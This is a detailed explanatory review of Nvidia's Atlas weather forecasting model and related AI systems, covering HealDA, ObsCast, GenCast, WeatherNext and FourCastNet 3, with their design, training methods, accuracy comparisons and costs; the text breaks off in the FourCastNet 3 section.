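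Microsoft's ObsCast is also trained without physics models. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to estimate surface weather from satellites, radar and nearby stations, using only station readings as the target. They then applied it to every point on a grid of about 5 km and used the resulting maps to train a second network to forecast. At American stations kept out of the training, the first network's temperature error was 5.9 per cent lower than that of NOAA's surface analysis, and its wind error was 17.5 per cent lower. The forecasts were mostly more accurate than those of NOAA's regional physics model for up to 18 hours. But ObsCast covers only the surface of one region, so it can't provide the starting conditions for a global model. Its forecasts also deteriorate towards the Canadian border,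 because it has little information about the weather arriving from outside the region. ECMWF's researchers are pursuing the same goal for the whole globe with GraphDOP and, since June 2026, AIFS-DOP, which forecast from observations alone.

*earth2studio.models.da.HealDA*, Nvidia's documentation page, describes HealDA as stateless, meaning it makes each analysis from scratch and can start at any time. This is a practical advantage for live forecasting over FuXiWeather2, which needed ten days of cycling to stabilize. But HealDA expects tables of observations in the format of NOAA's archive, and a live service would have to gather and prepare the same data within hours. Nvidia also warns that HealDA may do poorly in rare weather or conditions unlike those of 2000 to 2021, and that it does not enforce physical consistency, for example between pressure and wind.

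The published tests all use archived observations from 2022 and 2023. In January, Nvidia said that the start-up Brightband was running Atlas every day and that the US National Weather Service was evaluating the new models, but it did not name anyone using HealDA to start live forecasts.

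## How Atlas produces a 15-day global forecast

Atlas starts from an analysis made by HealDA or a weather agency and advances it six hours at a time. Its name is short for Atmospheric Transformer in Latent Space. A latent space is a compressed version of the data. One network predicts the weather on a coarse map, which keeps the computation manageable, and a second network restores the detail.

### One six-hour step

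The full map has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, with a point every quarter of a degree and 75 values at each point, or about 78 million numbers in all. Sixty-five of the values at each point are temperature, humidity, geopotential and two components of wind at 13 pressure levels. The other ten are wind at 10 and 100 metres (two components each), temperature at two metres, pressure at the surface and at sea level, total water vapour, sea temperature and precipitation. The Atlas paper lists only 74 values, leaving out surface pressure, which appears in Nvidia's model card, the description published with the model.

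Atlas first shrinks the map to 181 rows and 360 columns, one point per degree. It uses bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new value as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. About 4.9 million numbers remain, a sixteenth of the original. Atlas does the same with the map from six hours earlier. This stage involves no learning and keeps the variables separate, so temperature, for example, still has its own map.

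Let $x_0$ be the full map now, $x_{-1}$ the one from six hours ago and $x_1$ the one six hours ahead, and let $B$ stand for the shrinking. Then

$$z_0 = B(x_0), \qquad z_{-1} = B(x_{-1}), \qquad r_1 = B(x_1 - x_0)$$

Here $r_1$ is a coarse map of how the weather changes over the next six hours. The first network predicts it from $z_0$ and $z_{-1}$ by drawing one possible change at random, so each run gives another member of the ensemble.

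Kossaifi and colleagues adapted this 2.4-billion-parameter network from the Diffusion Transformer, a design that became popular for generating images. The network cuts the coarse map into 10,920 patches, each covering two degrees of latitude and three of longitude. It turns each patch into 3,328 numbers and passes them through 12 layers. The patch size was a compromise, because smaller patches consistently gave better predictions for a single step but needed more computing time and memory. With very small patches, the network also began to overfit and its longer forecasts became unstable.

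The network uses global attention, so every patch can draw on every other patch in each layer. Kossaifi and colleagues also tried local attention, which limits each patch to its neighbours, and found that global attention made forecasts much more stable. It is unclear why, since weather systems move no more than about 1,000 km in six hours and a single step should depend mostly on conditions nearby. The researchers suggest that long-range correlations in the atmosphere may be responsible. Another possibility is that global attention keeps the randomly drawn changes in distant regions consistent with each other, which would matter more with every step.

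The second network, the decoder $D$, has 1.8 billion parameters. It takes the coarse change and the current full map, and estimates the change in full detail. Adding this to the current map gives the forecast:

$$x_1 \approx x_0 + D(r_1, x_0)$$

The decoder divides the full map into 65,160 blocks of four by four points, one for each point on the coarse map, and attaches the coarse change at that point to the block. It also receives the angle of the sun, the height of the ground, and maps of land and sea. Attention is limited to a window of three by three blocks, which is about ten times faster than global attention for this many blocks. Information can spread by one block, or one degree, per layer, so it can travel up to 16 degrees over 16 layers.

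The decoder gets the positions of coasts, mountains and sharp fronts from the current map, and uses the coarse change to work out how the air around them develops. Kossaifi and colleagues compare the decoder to an ordinary forecasting model that also gets a coarse version of the right answer. The decoder's errors are typically a tenth of the first network's, so shrinking and restoring the map loses little accuracy. The decoder has no random element, so two members with the same current map and the same coarse change get the same fine detail. All new differences between members therefore begin on the coarse map.

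One argument for predicting on a coarse map is that small weather patterns quickly become unpredictable. Kovachki (2026), one of the paper's lead authors, notes in the talk *Data-Driven Weather Prediction* that patterns larger than about 1,000 km remain predictable for days, but those smaller than 100 km only for hours. At six hours, anything below 50 to 100 km is effectively unpredictable, so a network gains little by trying to forecast it. This does not fully justify the one-degree grid, whose points are 111 km apart at the equator. The coarse map loses some features that are still predictable after six hours, and the decoder has to recover them from the current full map.

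The new full map then becomes the starting point for the next of the sixty steps. Because the model carries both a full map and a coarse map forward, Nvidia's documentation page *earth2studio.models.px.Atlas* warns users to run longer forecasts as one continuous sequence. Feeding each full map back in by hand loses the internal coarse map and produces incorrect results.

### Why it predicts changes and uses an earlier map

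Z500 differs by several thousand m²/s² between the tropics and the poles, but at any one place it usually changes by only a few hundred in six hours. A network that outputs the whole state has to reproduce the large pattern very precisely to get the small change right. Predicting only the change avoids this, and even an output of zero gives a reasonable forecast, that the weather stays as it is. Kovachki describes the task as a "perturbation of identity", a small correction to a copy of the input. In tests, predicting changes was more accurate than predicting states. Kossaifi and colleagues also scale the changes separately from the states, so that the network works with numbers of a convenient size.

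The earlier map compensates for information lost in the shrinking. Two atmospheres can look identical on a coarse map but develop differently because their fine structure differs. The map from six hours ago helps to tell them apart because it shows how the weather has been developing. With a complete description of the current atmosphere, the earlier map would in principle be unnecessary, because the atmosphere is Markovian, meaning that what comes next depends only on its present state. Kossaifi and colleagues found that adding the earlier map made forecasts more stable at longer lead times.

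### Three ways to draw a change at random

Kossaifi and colleagues trained the first network in three ways, always with the same decoder. The version that Nvidia released first uses stochastic interpolants. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Interpolants and Föllmer Processes*, developed the form of this method that Atlas uses, and tried it on simulated turbulent fluids and on video. The idea is to build a random path from something known, the current state, to something unknown, the coming change:

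$$I_t = \alpha(t)\,z_0 + \beta(t)\,r_1 + \sigma(t)\,W_t$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and only marks the position on the path, so it has nothing to do with the time of day. $W_t$ is a random walk that starts at zero. As $t$ increases, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 and $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, while $\sigma$ falls to 0, so the path begins at $z_0$ and ends exactly at $r_1$. The simplest choice is $\alpha = \sigma = 1-t$ and $\beta = t$. (Kossaifi and colleagues also use straight lines, but print the condition that $\sigma$ is zero at both ends. A straight line of that kind would be zero throughout and leave no randomness.)

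In training, the researchers know both ends of the path from ERA5. They pick a random point on it and train a network $b$ to predict the velocity there, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,b(I_t, z_0, z_{-1}, t) - (\dot\alpha z_0 + \dot\beta r_1 + \dot\sigma W_t)\,\big|^2$$

where a dot means the rate of change with $t$. Suppose that at one point on the map the current value, after scaling, is 1.0 and the true change is 0.4. At $t = 0.25$, with a random walk that has reached 0.4, the path is at 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.15. The velocity is −1.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = −1.0. Moving from 1.15 at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 leads to exactly 0.4. With these straight lines, the target is always the velocity that would arrive at the true change on time. The network doesn't know the true change, however, so it learns the average velocity over all the changes that are still possible.

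To make a forecast, the software starts at $z_0$ and follows

$$dX_t = b(X_t, z_0, z_{-1}, t)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dW_t$$

in small steps. Each step moves the map in the direction that the network gives and adds a little noise. If a front could reach a city at six or at noon, the first steps head for a mixture of the two. The noise then happens to favour one of them, the network's average shifts towards it, and by $t = 1$ the map shows a sharp front at a definite time. Chen and colleagues proved that, if the network has learned the velocity perfectly, the results have exactly the right probabilities. Nvidia's software takes 60 of these small steps by default for every six hours of weather. A 15-day forecast therefore needs 3,600 of them, each with at least one pass through the network.

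Diffusion, the method behind GenCast, begins with pure noise instead of the current state. The network $s$ learns to remove noise $\xi$ of strength $\sigma$ from a true change, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,s(r_1 + \sigma\xi,\; z_0, z_{-1}, \sigma) + \frac{\xi}{\sigma}\,\Big|^2$$

At the minimum, $s$ points from the noisy map towards more probable ones. (Kossaifi and colleagues print a minus sign before the last term, which would train the network to point the wrong way.) A forecast follows $s$ as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. Training with a wide range of noise strengths can give excellent forecasts for about a week but often makes later ones worse, so the researchers gave up some accuracy in the first days to keep the forecast stable. They see a future advantage in users being able to steer diffusion models, for example towards the ensemble members in which a particular region suffers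 a disaster.

Interpolants are not obviously better than diffusion for this task. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026), in *Xaurora*, used interpolants to turn Aurora, Microsoft's single-forecast model, into an ensemble model. They argue that a path between two successive states of the atmosphere suits this task better than one that starts from noise. The argument applies less directly to Atlas, where the path leads from a state to a change, which looks quite different from a state. Kossaifi and colleagues rate their interpolant version as the most accurate of the three, while Walt and colleagues describe it as performing similarly to the diffusion version.

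The third way, CRPS training, needs only one pass per forecast step. The network $f$ takes the two coarse maps and a list of 3,328 random numbers, $\xi$, which influences every layer. The extra connections increase its size from 2.4 to 3.3 billion parameters. In training, it makes two predictions, $a = f(z_0, z_{-1}, \xi)$ and $a' = f(z_0, z_{-1}, \xi')$, and the researchers compare them with the true change $y$ using

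$$C(a, a'; y) = |a - y| + |a' - y| - |a - a'|$$

which is twice the fair CRPS for two members. The first two terms reward accuracy and the last rewards variety. With so few members, the score has a weakness. If $a$ is exactly right, the first term is zero and the other two cancel, so $a'$ can be anywhere at no cost. ECMWF avoids this by mixing the fair and ordinary versions of the score. Google DeepMind, in the model FGN, keeps the list of random numbers short.

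Because the CRPS compares maps point by point, training on it also tends to lose fine detail. Kossaifi and colleagues address both problems with an additional term:

$$\mathcal{L} = C(a, a'; r_1) + \lambda\, C\big(|S(a)|, |S(a')|; |S(r_1)|\big)$$

$S$ splits a map into waves around the globe, from planet-sized ones to short ripples, and $|S|$ is the strength of each wave regardless of its position. The extra term penalizes a prediction for having too few ripples, but not for putting a front in the wrong place. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the term counts. Training was stable with the term, and the researchers needed neither ECMWF's mixture nor a short list of random numbers.

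In October 2026, *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* introduced ASTRA, which also predicts 75 variables on a quarter-degree grid. During training, a frozen copy of the forecasting model extracts features from predicted and real maps, and the training compares the two sets. From day nine, the spread of ASTRA's ensemble matches its errors more closely than the spreads of GenCast and the IFS ENS match theirs.

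Nvidia has released two of the three versions of Atlas. The model card from the launch covers only the interpolant version. A later card adds the much faster CRPS version but does not list the diffusion version.

### Training

During development, Nvidia's researchers trained only on ERA5 data up to 2016 and used 2017 to 2019 to choose between designs, according to the model card. They then trained the final networks on all forty years from 1980 to 2019.

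The researchers trained the networks on 32 GPUs, either A100s or H100s with 80 GB of memory, each handling one example at a time. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each round changes the network, fell gradually over 100,000 rounds. The researchers then reset it to 80 per cent of its original value and began another cycle. The decoder and the interpolant and diffusion networks went through three cycles each, and the CRPS network went through six. Three cycles amount to 9.6 million examples, or about 160 passes through the forty years of data, and six cycles amount to twice that.

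HealDA went through its training data about as many times as the CRPS network did, and it partly memorized the data. A forecasting network should be less prone to memorization because each global map gives it far more separate examples, but the trouble with very small patches shows that Atlas can overfit too.

Atlas also skips a final training stage that many other models need, in which the network trains on its own forecasts over several steps to learn to cope with its own mistakes. Walt and colleagues call this stage crucial for long-range performance. It takes a lot of computation with diffusion and interpolant methods, because every six-hour step already consists of many small ones. Kossaifi and colleagues found that Atlas remains stable for 15 days without this training, which they attribute to the interpolated coarse maps.

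### Interpolation or learned compression

Developers of image and video generators usually train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data. Its encoder compresses the data into fewer numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the data from them. To test their simpler choice, Kossaifi and colleagues built the most accurate autoencoder they could. It reduced each map to a grid of 195 by 390 points with 64 values each, almost exactly as many numbers as the interpolated map contains. They then trained interpolant models to forecast using this learned compression. One predicted the next compressed state, and another predicted the compressed change, for which they trained a second autoencoder.

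These forecasts were competitive at 6 and 12 hours. After that, their errors accumulated faster than those of Atlas, and they fell behind the IFS ENS. The model that predicted changes deteriorated faster than the one that predicted states, even though its autoencoder reconstructed the data more accurately.

Kossaifi and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which mixes temperature, wind, humidity and other variables into shared numbers. That makes sense for the three colours of a photograph but less sense for quantities as different as these. The compressed maps have two problems that interpolation avoids. They contain a lot of small-scale variation, and two maps that are close together in time can end up far apart in the compressed space, so the forecasting network has to predict a large jump where the weather has hardly changed.

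Simple interpolation in both directions also failed, because enlarging the coarse map without a trained network gave very large errors. Atlas uses interpolation to shrink the map and a trained decoder to enlarge it, and this combination had the smallest errors in both restoring maps and forecasting.

The test compares complete systems, so the advantage may not come from interpolation alone. The Atlas decoder also receives the full current map, while the autoencoder, as the paper describes it, has to rebuild everything from compressed data. Learned compression can also work better than it did in this test. *LaDCast* (Zhuang and Duraisamy, 2025) forecasts entirely in a learned compressed space and came close to the IFS ENS, although Atlas beats the IFS ENS on most variables.

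### General-purpose or weather-specific

Kossaifi and colleagues conclude from Atlas that scaling up a general-purpose model is sufficient for state-of-the-art forecasts, and that forecasting weather does not require intricate architectures or special training methods. In the abstract on Nvidia's research site, they claim only that such a model "can be more effective" than one with domain-specific complexity.

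Most developers of global models have taken the opposite view. Some, including the makers of the FourCastNet family, use mathematical operations designed for a sphere. GraphCast and GenCast represent the atmosphere as a network of points spaced almost evenly around the globe. Pangu-Weather and FengWu use transformers, but with special ways of dividing the atmosphere or combining its vertical levels.

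The argument for such designs is that the network doesn't have to learn what people already know. On a map with straight lines of latitude and longitude, a storm near the pole looks far wider than the same storm near the equator. A general-purpose network must learn from examples that the two behave alike, but a spherical design can treat them alike from the start. This should matter most when data are limited, and forty years of weather is a small dataset compared with the text or images used to train other large models.

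Kossaifi and colleagues reply that these designs are complicated to build and slow to run, which makes them hard to enlarge. During development, they found that giving the main network more computation consistently improved the forecasts. They think a large enough network learns the physical relationships by itself. All three training methods worked with the same basic network, which they also count in favour of their design.

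*U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) provides independent support using a U-Net, a standard network for processing images. The researchers first trained it to make single forecasts, then used the CRPS to train it for a much shorter time to make ensembles. They added randomness through dropout, switching off a random tenth of the connections in certain layers. The network's code is under 300 lines long, compared with more than 3,000 for the graph-based models. On a 1.5-degree grid, U-Cast matched GenCast overall. Its CRPS was up to 3 per cent better than GenCast's for some variables and lead times, and up to 23.7 per cent better than that of the IFS ENS.

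U-Cast supports one half of the argument for Atlas, that a general-purpose design can compete. It offers little evidence for the other half, that success depends on scale, because it needed less than 12 days of computing on a single H200 GPU. Rühling Cachay and colleagues credit efficient training instead. They also chose a network that works mainly with neighbouring points, reasoning that weather is mostly local over short periods, and used global attention only at its coarsest levels. It is not known whether the same approach would work on a quarter-degree grid, which has 36 times as many points.

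There is little evidence from Atlas itself that network size contributed to its success. Kossaifi and colleagues observed during early development that larger networks helped, but they describe the role of size in their success as speculation. They did not test it directly by training a weather-specific network of the same size on the same data. GenCast, their main comparison, differs from Atlas in time step and training as well as architecture.

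Atlas is also less general than the conclusion suggests. Kossaifi and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder and decoder benefited from a "more bespoke approach". The one-degree grid is based on how long weather patterns of different sizes remain predictable, the decoder joins the edges of the map as on a sphere, and the extra term in CRPS training uses waves on a sphere. The network that predicts the coarse change is the general-purpose part, and the results support the claim of generality best for that network.

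Nvidia still offers both kinds of model. Its *earth2studio.models.px* overview page lists Atlas alongside FourCastNet 3, which it describes as a geometric approach. The two models are close in accuracy when both start from HealDA's analyses.

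## How accurate Atlas is

Kossaifi and colleagues tested Atlas on the weather of 2020, which they had kept out of its training data. They started forecasts at midnight UTC on 28 dates: the 2nd and 16th of every month, plus the 8th from January to April. Each forecast ran for 15 days with 56 members. They used ERA5 for both the starting states and the values they scored the forecasts against.

Nvidia's researchers compared Atlas with the IFS ENS and with GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model. They chose GenCast because they considered it the strongest public model trained on similar ERA5 data, and they ran it themselves on the same dates with the same number of ensemble members. GenCast forecasts in 12-hour steps, while Atlas uses six-hour steps.

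Some dates are harder to forecast than others, whatever the model. To allow for this, the researchers took the difference between the two models' scores on each date and tested whether the average difference could be due to chance. If the average difference is $\bar d$ and it varies between dates with a standard deviation of $s$, the test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{28}}$$

A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if $t$ is above about 2.05 or below −2.05. If Atlas were 2 per cent better on average, but the difference typically varied by 6 per cent from date to date, $t$ would be only 1.8 with 28 dates, which is not significant. With 100 independent dates, $t$ would be 3.3. A test on 28 dates can therefore miss small but real differences.

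### Results against GenCast

The interpolant version of Atlas, which Nvidia released first, did best. It beat GenCast on both CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean in forecasts up to about seven days ahead, and after that the difference was not statistically significant. The diffusion version was roughly level with GenCast on everything except Z500, where it was worse. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days of the forecast and better at around 8 to 10 days.

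The interpolant version's lead is the most secure of these results because it lasts a whole week and covers most variables. The CRPS version's gain at 8 to 10 days is less certain. The researchers made many comparisons, and at a 5 per cent threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will appear statistically significant by chance. Errors at neighbouring lead times also tend to be correlated, so a chance gain on day eight will often last until day ten.

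Kossaifi and colleagues conclude that Atlas outperforms GenCast with any of the three methods, but their results support this only for the interpolant version.

The diffusion version is the best test of the Atlas network itself, because GenCast also uses diffusion. Atlas's general-purpose transformer did no better than GenCast's weather-specific network, although Atlas has 4.2 billion parameters including the decoder and GenCast has about 57 million, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026). Atlas's lead over GenCast appeared only when the researchers replaced diffusion with interpolants and kept the network the same. The lead may therefore owe more to the way of drawing changes at random than to the size of the network. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the researchers had given up some short-range accuracy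 in the diffusion version to keep long forecasts stable.

### Results against the IFS ENS

All three versions beat the IFS ENS by a wider margin than they beat GenCast. The gains were largest for wind near the ground, where the CRPS was almost 50 per cent lower at the start and stayed more than 10 per cent lower for six days. Atlas kept an advantage to day 15 for most variables, including temperature and humidity at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. For Z500, the advantage had mostly disappeared after day 12.

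Much of the early gain comes from scoring against ERA5, which favours models that start from it. The midnight start times also helped Atlas, because ERA5's estimate for midnight draws on more observations made after that hour than its estimates for 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. do. GenCast had the same advantages, so they don't affect its comparison with Atlas.

The IFS ENS has also improved since 2020, with a finer grid and, in May 2026, another upgrade of the underlying physics model.

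Atlas fell behind the IFS ENS when its forecasts started from HealDA's analyses instead of ERA5.

### Too little spread

The members of an Atlas ensemble are too close together, though only slightly in the interpolant version. GenCast's members often differ too much at longer lead times. The CRPS version of Atlas has the least spread of the three, and Kossaifi and colleagues note that FourCastNet 3, which Nvidia also trained on the CRPS, behaves the same way.

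A forecast spread that is too narrow matters most to people who need to know the chance of unusual weather. For example, if the spread were 80 per cent of what it should be and the errors followed a bell curve, the range meant to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time would miss it 19 per cent of the time instead of 10.

Kossaifi and colleagues think that, in practice, training on the CRPS pushes a network harder to reduce errors than to keep the members apart. Google's researchers give another explanation in *WeatherNext 3*. They say a network learns too little spread because it learns how much it needs from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. This would fit the CRPS version of Atlas, which went through its training data twice as often as the other two versions.

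Google's remedy is to switch off random parts of the network. In training, all members of an ensemble have the same parts missing at each step, so the missing parts can't create variety among them. In real forecasts, each member has different parts missing, which adds spread that the training did not account for.

In live use, the spread of an Atlas ensemble would probably fall further short of its forecast error. The test started every member from the same ERA5 state it used as the truth, so the ensemble did not have to represent the initial error that a real analysis would contain.

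### Cyclones and Storm Dennis

Kossaifi and colleagues also tested the interpolant version on tropical cyclones, because global average scores reveal little about how well a model forecasts individual storms. Of the 118 storms in the international archive for 2020, they kept the 46 that lasted at least seven days. They started one forecast per storm, at the time of its first entry in the archive, and ran 32 members of each model. They then used TempestExtremes, a standard program, to find cyclones in the forecast maps and trace their paths.

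Atlas and GenCast forecast cyclones about equally well. Their errors in position were similar for the first 80 hours, after which Atlas was more accurate. Their errors in wind speed were similar for six days, and then GenCast was slightly better. The researchers don't report a significance test for these results. They selected storms known to have lasted a week, so the test doesn't show how well either model forecasts short-lived storms, or how often it predicts a cyclone that never forms.

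Atlas looks better in three individual storms than in the averages, though three storms out of 46 can't outweigh those averages. Hurricane Eta struck Nicaragua in November 2020 and then turned east, towards Cuba and Florida. More Atlas members than GenCast members predicted the turn. Both models put Cyclone Damien's landfall in Western Australia too far east, but Atlas was closer. For Krovanh, a weaker storm, GenCast's tracks ended before they reached southern Vietnam, while Atlas's continued.

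Storm Dennis, one of the most intense storms ever recorded outside the tropics, deepened explosively on 13 February 2020 and brought damaging wind and heavy rain to the British Isles on the 15th and 16th. Kossaifi and colleagues started a forecast from 11 February with the interpolant version and published maps from the first two members. Both members captured the rapid deepening and the full strength of the wind two to four days ahead. On the fifth day, the forecast wind was slightly too weak over and west of Wales.

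The two members show that single members look like real weather, which the CRPS doesn't measure, but they can't show what probability the ensemble gave to a storm of this strength. The researchers also split the wind maps into waves of different lengths. The members had about as much energy at each length as ERA5, apart from a small deficit at wavelengths below about 200 km. This deficit did not grow over the five days, so the forecasts did not blur with time.

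### What a forecast costs

Kossaifi and colleagues timed each model on a single A100 GPU. They give the time per step, but a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps with Atlas and 30 with GenCast. The last column of the table assumes that each timing is for one member and that a single GPU runs the members one after another.

| Model | Time per step | Steps | One 15-day forecast | 56 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
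| Atlas, interpolant | 94 seconds | 60 | 94 minutes | 88 hours |
| Atlas, diffusion | 88 seconds | 60 | 88 minutes | 82 hours |
| Atlas, CRPS | 3.3 seconds | 60 | 3.3 minutes | 3 hours |
| GenCast | 140 seconds | 30 | 70 minutes | 65 hours |

According to the paper's conclusion, Atlas gets better results "at a reduced computational cost compared to GenCast". A single step of the interpolant version does take less computation than a step of GenCast, but a whole forecast takes about a third longer because Atlas produces a map every six hours instead of every twelve. The more frequent maps help with tracking a fast-moving storm, but not with estimating next week's average temperature.

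The CRPS version uses less compute, by a factor of about 21. No version is both faster than GenCast and more accurate in the first week. The interpolant version suits someone who needs the best forecast for the next few days and has many GPUs, while the CRPS version makes large ensembles practical.

### Nvidia's claims at the launch

Nvidia said in its announcement that Atlas outperforms "leading open models on the most common forecasting variables" on standard benchmarks. Its product page names GenCast as an example. The comparison with GenCast supports the claim for the interpolant version in the first week of a forecast. The plural "models" is harder to justify, because GenCast is the only open AI model in the test.

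The usual benchmark, WeatherBench 2, scores forecasts from 732 start times in 2020, two per day. Kossaifi and colleagues used the same kinds of score but only 28 start times.

Mike Pritchard, Nvidia's director of climate simulation, went further at a briefing before the launch, saying that Atlas outperforms GenCast "across more than 70 weather variables", according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's new AI models enhance weather forecasting*. The published results don't support that wording. Atlas predicts 75 variables, but Kossaifi and colleagues concentrate on six in their discussion: Z500, temperature and humidity at 850 hPa, total water vapour, and the two components of wind near the ground. They also found no significant advantage for the interpolant version in the second week, and the other two versions have clear weaknesses against GenCast.

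### How far the results carry over to live forecasts

A single year contains few extreme events, and a model that does well on average may still fail on a record heatwave. Kossaifi and colleagues recommend testing Atlas on other years and on more kinds of extreme weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) compares four AI ensembles, including U-Cast and a small version of GenCast, with the IFS ENS on extremes, but it does not test Atlas.

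The ERA5 starting states are a more serious limitation, because live forecasts start from operational analyses, which resemble the model's training data less. In *RealBench*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticize weather benchmarks in general for relying so heavily on ERA5.

Other developers handle the difference by fine-tuning their models, which means training them for a short extra round on ECMWF's operational analyses. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* describes a version of GenCast fine-tuned this way. Kossaifi and colleagues compared Atlas with the version that wasn't fine-tuned, which was fair to both models but leaves open how they would compare in daily use. They suggest fine-tuning Atlas on operational analyses next, so that they can compare it with ECMWF's AIFS ensemble and Google's FGN, which they call "more contemporary baselines".

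### Where Atlas stands in late 2026

GenCast was no longer the strongest AI ensemble when Nvidia announced Atlas. ECMWF had described AIFS-CRPS, the model behind its AIFS ensemble, in December 2024, and Google had described FGN in June 2025. Both groups trained their models on the CRPS instead of using diffusion.

Google says FGN improves on GenCast by around 10 to 20 per cent across variables, levels and lead times, and runs eight times faster. If this is right, FGN should be clearly ahead of Atlas in the second week, when Atlas and GenCast are indistinguishable. The first week is harder to judge, because Kossaifi and colleagues don't give an average figure for Atlas's lead over GenCast. FGN is also much smaller than Atlas, with four networks of about 180 million parameters each. This is further evidence that size isn't the main reason for accurate forecasts.

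Google now offers FGN under the name WeatherNext 2. Google's *Model deprecation* records that the company retired its GenCast forecast datasets on 29 July 2026, and Google (2026) announced on 6 August that it was making WeatherNext 2 open. Beating GenCast therefore no longer makes Atlas the leading open model. Google also trained WeatherNext 2 directly on records of past cyclones, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. Atlas predicted cyclone tracks only modestly better than GenCast did.

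Smaller research models have overtaken GenCast too. *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that beat it by more than 2 per cent in a test on a 1.5-degree grid, with about a tenth of the computing. ASTRA, the quarter-degree model published in October 2026, had a lower CRPS than GenCast in 513 of 600 combinations of variable and lead time, according to *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*. It led in 456 of the 500 combinations at lead times of three days or more, but in only 57 of the 100 at shorter ones. It had a lower RMSE in 392 of the 600. ASTRA's developers used all 732 start times, so their result rests on much more data than the one for Atlas. The counts don't show how large ASTRA's leads were.

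ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) reports that ECMWF now runs its AIFS ensemble, AIFS ENS, as a regular service. ECMWF introduced a second version on 12 May 2026. Fifty of the ensemble's members start from slightly different initial conditions, taken from the IFS ENS, so the ensemble includes uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere.

Google launched WeatherNext 3, the newest of these systems, on 3 September 2026. In tests on data from 2024, it improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5 per cent on most variables above the surface, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. Google also compared it with the second version of AIFS ENS, using live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026, and WeatherNext 3 was about 10 per cent better on average in the first week. The test covered only six weeks of one summer, and Google ran it on its own model. But WeatherNext 3 also predicted temperature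 and humidity more accurately at weather stations that were not in its training data, and those measurements don't depend on either system's analysis.

WeatherNext 3 is also more detailed than Atlas. It predicts surface weather in one-hour steps instead of six-hour steps, on a grid of 0.1 degrees instead of 0.25, and makes a new forecast every hour from fresh satellite images.

Single members from Atlas may still be more realistic than those from WeatherNext 3. Because Google trained WeatherNext 3 to be accurate point by point, its individual maps contain faint hexagonal patterns, and some of its temperature forecasts jump every six hours. Nvidia trained the interpolant version of Atlas to generate whole maps, which should make such faults less likely. That would help someone who feeds each member into a flood model, for example. *WeatherNext 3* cites the Atlas paper but doesn't compare the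 two models, and nobody seems to have tested them on the same dates.

### Independent and live scores

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* includes Atlas in an outside test of ten AI models. The test covers 30 start dates spread over all seasons, including the 2021 Texas freeze and the 2023 European heatwave. It uses only one member of each model, so it doesn't measure how good Atlas is as an ensemble.

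A single member is also at a disadvantage against a model that predicts the average outcome. In a perfect ensemble, the truth behaves like one more member. If the members vary around their mean with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $\sigma^2$ for the mean of a very large ensemble and $2\sigma^2$ for a single member. The member's RMSE is therefore $\sqrt 2$ times as large, or about 41 per cent higher. The test is more informative about realism. Like the Storm Dennis maps, it shows that Atlas keeps its small-scale energy as the forecast goes on.

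Neither Nvidia nor Brightband, the American start-up that runs Atlas every day, appears to have published scores for Atlas's daily forecasts, so its accuracy in live use remains unknown. The best evidence would come from Brightband, which publishes a live ranking of weather models called Operational WeatherBench. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) cites Brightband's evaluations as independent support for the claim in its title. Brightband's chief executive, Julian Green, said in Nvidia's announcement that an open model "allows easier comparison".

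## FourCastNet 3, a faster global model

Nvidia's collection includes a second global model, FourCastNet 3, released in July 2025, six months before Atlas. Its main attraction is speed. It makes a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one H100, whereas the first released version of Atlas takes about an hour and a half on an older A100. The model card, Nvidia's *Earth-2 FourCastNet 3* (2025), lists 711 million parameters, about a sixth as many as Atlas, and 72 variables. These are Atlas's 75 variables without surface pressure, sea temperature and precipitation.

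### From a flat map to a sphere

*FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first model of that name in February 2022. In August, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) reported in a second paper called *FourCastNet* that they could train it in 67 minutes on 3,072 GPUs and that it ran 80,000 times faster than a physics-based model. They described its accuracy only as "approaching" the state of the art.

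The first FourCastNet relied on the Fourier transform, which splits a map into waves of different lengths. The network adjusts the waves and adds them up again, which lets every place influence every other with little computation. But an ordinary Fourier transform treats the map as flat, with opposite edges joined. The east and west edges of a world map do meet, but the transform also joins the North Pole to the South Pole.

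In *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), Bonev, Kurth and colleagues blamed this assumption for visible artifacts and a loss of energy in the forecasts. These faults build up from step to step, so they matter more in longer forecasts. They switched to spherical harmonics, waves that fit around a globe without a seam. Their model still produced plausible weather after a simulated year, or 1,460 steps. Nvidia uses this design in FourCastNet 2.

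### Global and local filters

FourCastNet 3 is built from convolutions, which apply the same pattern of weights, called a filter, at every point of a map. On a flat map, a filter ten points wide covers 278 km from east to west at the equator but only 48 km at 80 degrees north. FourCastNet 3 avoids this by rotating each filter around the globe, so that the filter keeps its size and shape (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025).

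They use two kinds. The global filters work on spherical harmonics. If $\hat u_\ell^m$ is the strength of one wave in the map $u$, the filter multiplies it by a learned number:

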